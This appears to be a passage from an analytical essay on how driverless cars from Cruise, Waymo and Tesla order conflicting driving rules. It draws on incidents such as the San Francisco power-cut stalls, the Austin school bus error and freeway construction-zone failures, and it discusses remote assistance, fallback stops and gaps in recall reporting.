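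Cruise paused its driverless fleet and changed the software so that a car in the same situation would stay still. It estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, waiting for a remote worker's confirmation before moving would also have prevented the dragging. A Waymo later stayed still after a collision in Santa Monica. Santa Monica Daily Press reports that it braked from 17 mph, struck a student who had crossed between stationary cars, and stopped in its lane. A remote agent called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb. The car stood in a traffic lane until then, but that was clearly a smaller risk than moving too soon.

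Waymo's failures at motorway roadworks are harder to classify. In April 2026, six of its cars in Phoenix failed to recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them into construction zones, which is a failure of perception. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes this to wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. Waymo's update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them a higher priority and made cars slow down when they detect that they may be in one.

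The problem came back in November. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that three Waymo cars entered a closed section of Route 101 on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass police officers who were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 so that debris could be cleared. Accounts of this attempt differ. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* says the car edged towards a gap, hesitated and rejoined the queue after officers closed the gap. Barmann's *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* (2026) says it tried to speed past in the fast lane and then steer round an officer who had swerved.

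On either account, there was no dilemma. The car could have stayed behind the police without breaking any rule, and this would only have delayed its passengers. It isn't clear whether the car failed to recognise what the police were doing or recognised it and still put progress first.

California's DMV has barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways since 11 November, and Waymo paused its freeway rides in other states too. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the restriction will last until the company shows it has corrected the problem. According to Potter, the DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Requiring proof of both detection and response is sensible because nobody outside the company knows which one failed.

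### Asking a human during a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and then take turns. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sometimes requested confirmation from a remote worker that it was safe to go, a precaution left over from the company's early operations. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog built up, and cars waited in the road for an answer.

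*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. Those stops add up to more than two days. Some of the cars blocked fire engines and buses. The city's dispatchers called Waymo's first-responder hotline 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency personnel once waited on hold for 53 minutes.

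The company's confirmation rule conflicted with the need to keep junctions clear. The cars could have resolved this by following the four-way stop rule without asking for confirmation. Instead they waited, as if confirmation mattered more than clearing the junction. That priority may be reasonable when one car is unsure what it sees, but it is a poor one when hundreds of cars need the same confirmation.

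Cars can wait minutes for remote help when requests arrive faster than workers can answer them. Suppose, with invented figures, that ten remote workers cover a city and each request takes 30 seconds, so they can answer 20 a minute. If a power cut produces 30 requests a minute, the queue grows by ten cars every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the next one to ask will wait 15 minutes. For actual staffing, Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives about 70 agents on duty for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Waymo puts the typical one-way delay on the connection at a quarter of a second or less, so a wait of several minutes is due to a lack of free workers.

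In Fortune (2025), Philip Koopman, a professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an operational management failure. That seems right, though the software's confirmation rule created the demand that Waymo's staff could not meet. Waymo has since given its cars information about regional power cuts so that they hesitate less. It also said it would revise its confirmation rules and emergency procedures.

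Bryant Walker Smith has argued for four years that the industry's definition of a minimal risk condition needs a minimum standard. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he cites the cars that stopped in junctions and traffic lanes as the reason. With such a standard, a developer could no longer treat every stop as a safe fallback. The car behind the lorry would have to look for a better place to stop, or at least stopping in the lane would count as a failure.

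Even when Waymo's remote workers answer promptly, most of them only give advice. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that only a specialist team based in the United States can move a stopped car. In San Francisco, firefighters and police officers have often had to move the cars, which both the city and Waymo consider a problem, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority.

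### When the human is wrong

On 12 January 2026, about two months after the school bus update, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus that was picking up children. The car then sent a remote agent a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals, according to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigator. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody crashed.

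The rules did not conflict here. The car's initial decision was right, and the agent made the mistake. Senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies about remote assistance, and his office reports that all of them said their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The agent's mistake casts doubt on that assurance, because a car asks about a fact only when it is unsure, and so has little basis for rejecting the answer. The German requirement that a car refuse dangerous manoeuvres from its supervisor faces the same difficulty.

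As one remedy, the company could let one agent keep a car stopped but require two to send it past a bus. A wrong "yes" makes the car wait a little longer than necessary, but a wrong "no" could kill a child. If each agent is wrong once in 100 times and their errors are independent, both will be wrong only once in 10,000. The errors may not be independent if both agents look at the same blurred image, and the extra check would lengthen the queue in a power cut.

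### Getting out of the way of emergency vehicles

In July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to driverless car developers about a pattern of interference with first responders. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. The regulator called this a "functional insufficiency" and said emergency scenes are not rare edge cases. It demanded meetings with developers by the end of the month. Leong (2026) reports in *NHTSA Slams Self-Driving Cars For Blocking Fire Trucks And Ambulances* that first responders had told regulators that driverless fleets seemed to be getting worse.

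The letter groups several different problems. A car that doesn't recognise a flare has a perception problem, while a car that blocks an ambulance because it is waiting for remote help has a badly designed fallback. A car at a red light with an ambulance behind it may face a real conflict between rules, though many traffic codes resolve it with an exception. NHTSA gave too little detail about individual incidents to show how common each problem is.

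It did tell developers that their cars must "get out of the way" of emergency workers. This is good advice, but the school bus recall shows what can go wrong if developers make it an unconditional priority. Waymo's cars passed those buses because they were trying to get out of the way.

### What the reports leave out

Companies rarely publish their rule orderings, so outsiders have to infer them from what the cars did. The same behaviour often has another explanation.

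| Event | Ordering the behaviour suggests | Another explanation, or a contributing one |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's rolling stops | A smooth journey above a full stop, under seven conditions | None needed, since Tesla disclosed the conditions |
| School buses, 2025 | Getting out of the way above staying stopped | The car wrongly predicted that the bus was about to move |
| Flooded road | Keeping moving above avoiding the water | The car underestimated the depth |
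| Cruise crash | Clearing the lane above staying still | The car misclassified the collision, as Cruise reported |
| Power cut | Confirmation above clearing the junction | The software never compared the two |
| Police on Interstate 280 | Progress above police directions | The car did not recognise the police operation |

To tell these explanations apart, an investigator would need the car's record of what it detected, which rules it applied and which trajectories it rejected. The public recall reports contain very little of this. The field for the cause of the defect is blank in all three of Waymo's reports, although the company explains the school bus error elsewhere in the form.

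Even basic facts can depend on what a company chooses to disclose. Cruise did not volunteer that its car had dragged the pedestrian, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo told a state regulator at a January 2026 hearing that its stalled cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances". The figure of nearly 1,600 stops became public in March. Obstructions and stops are different measures, so both statements may be true, but they give very different impressions of how well the fallback worked.

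Recall reports are also a biased sample, because nobody files one when a car handles a conflict between rules well, for example by driving sensibly round a broken-down lorry. These cases therefore can't show how often cars face such conflicts, or how often they resolve them well.
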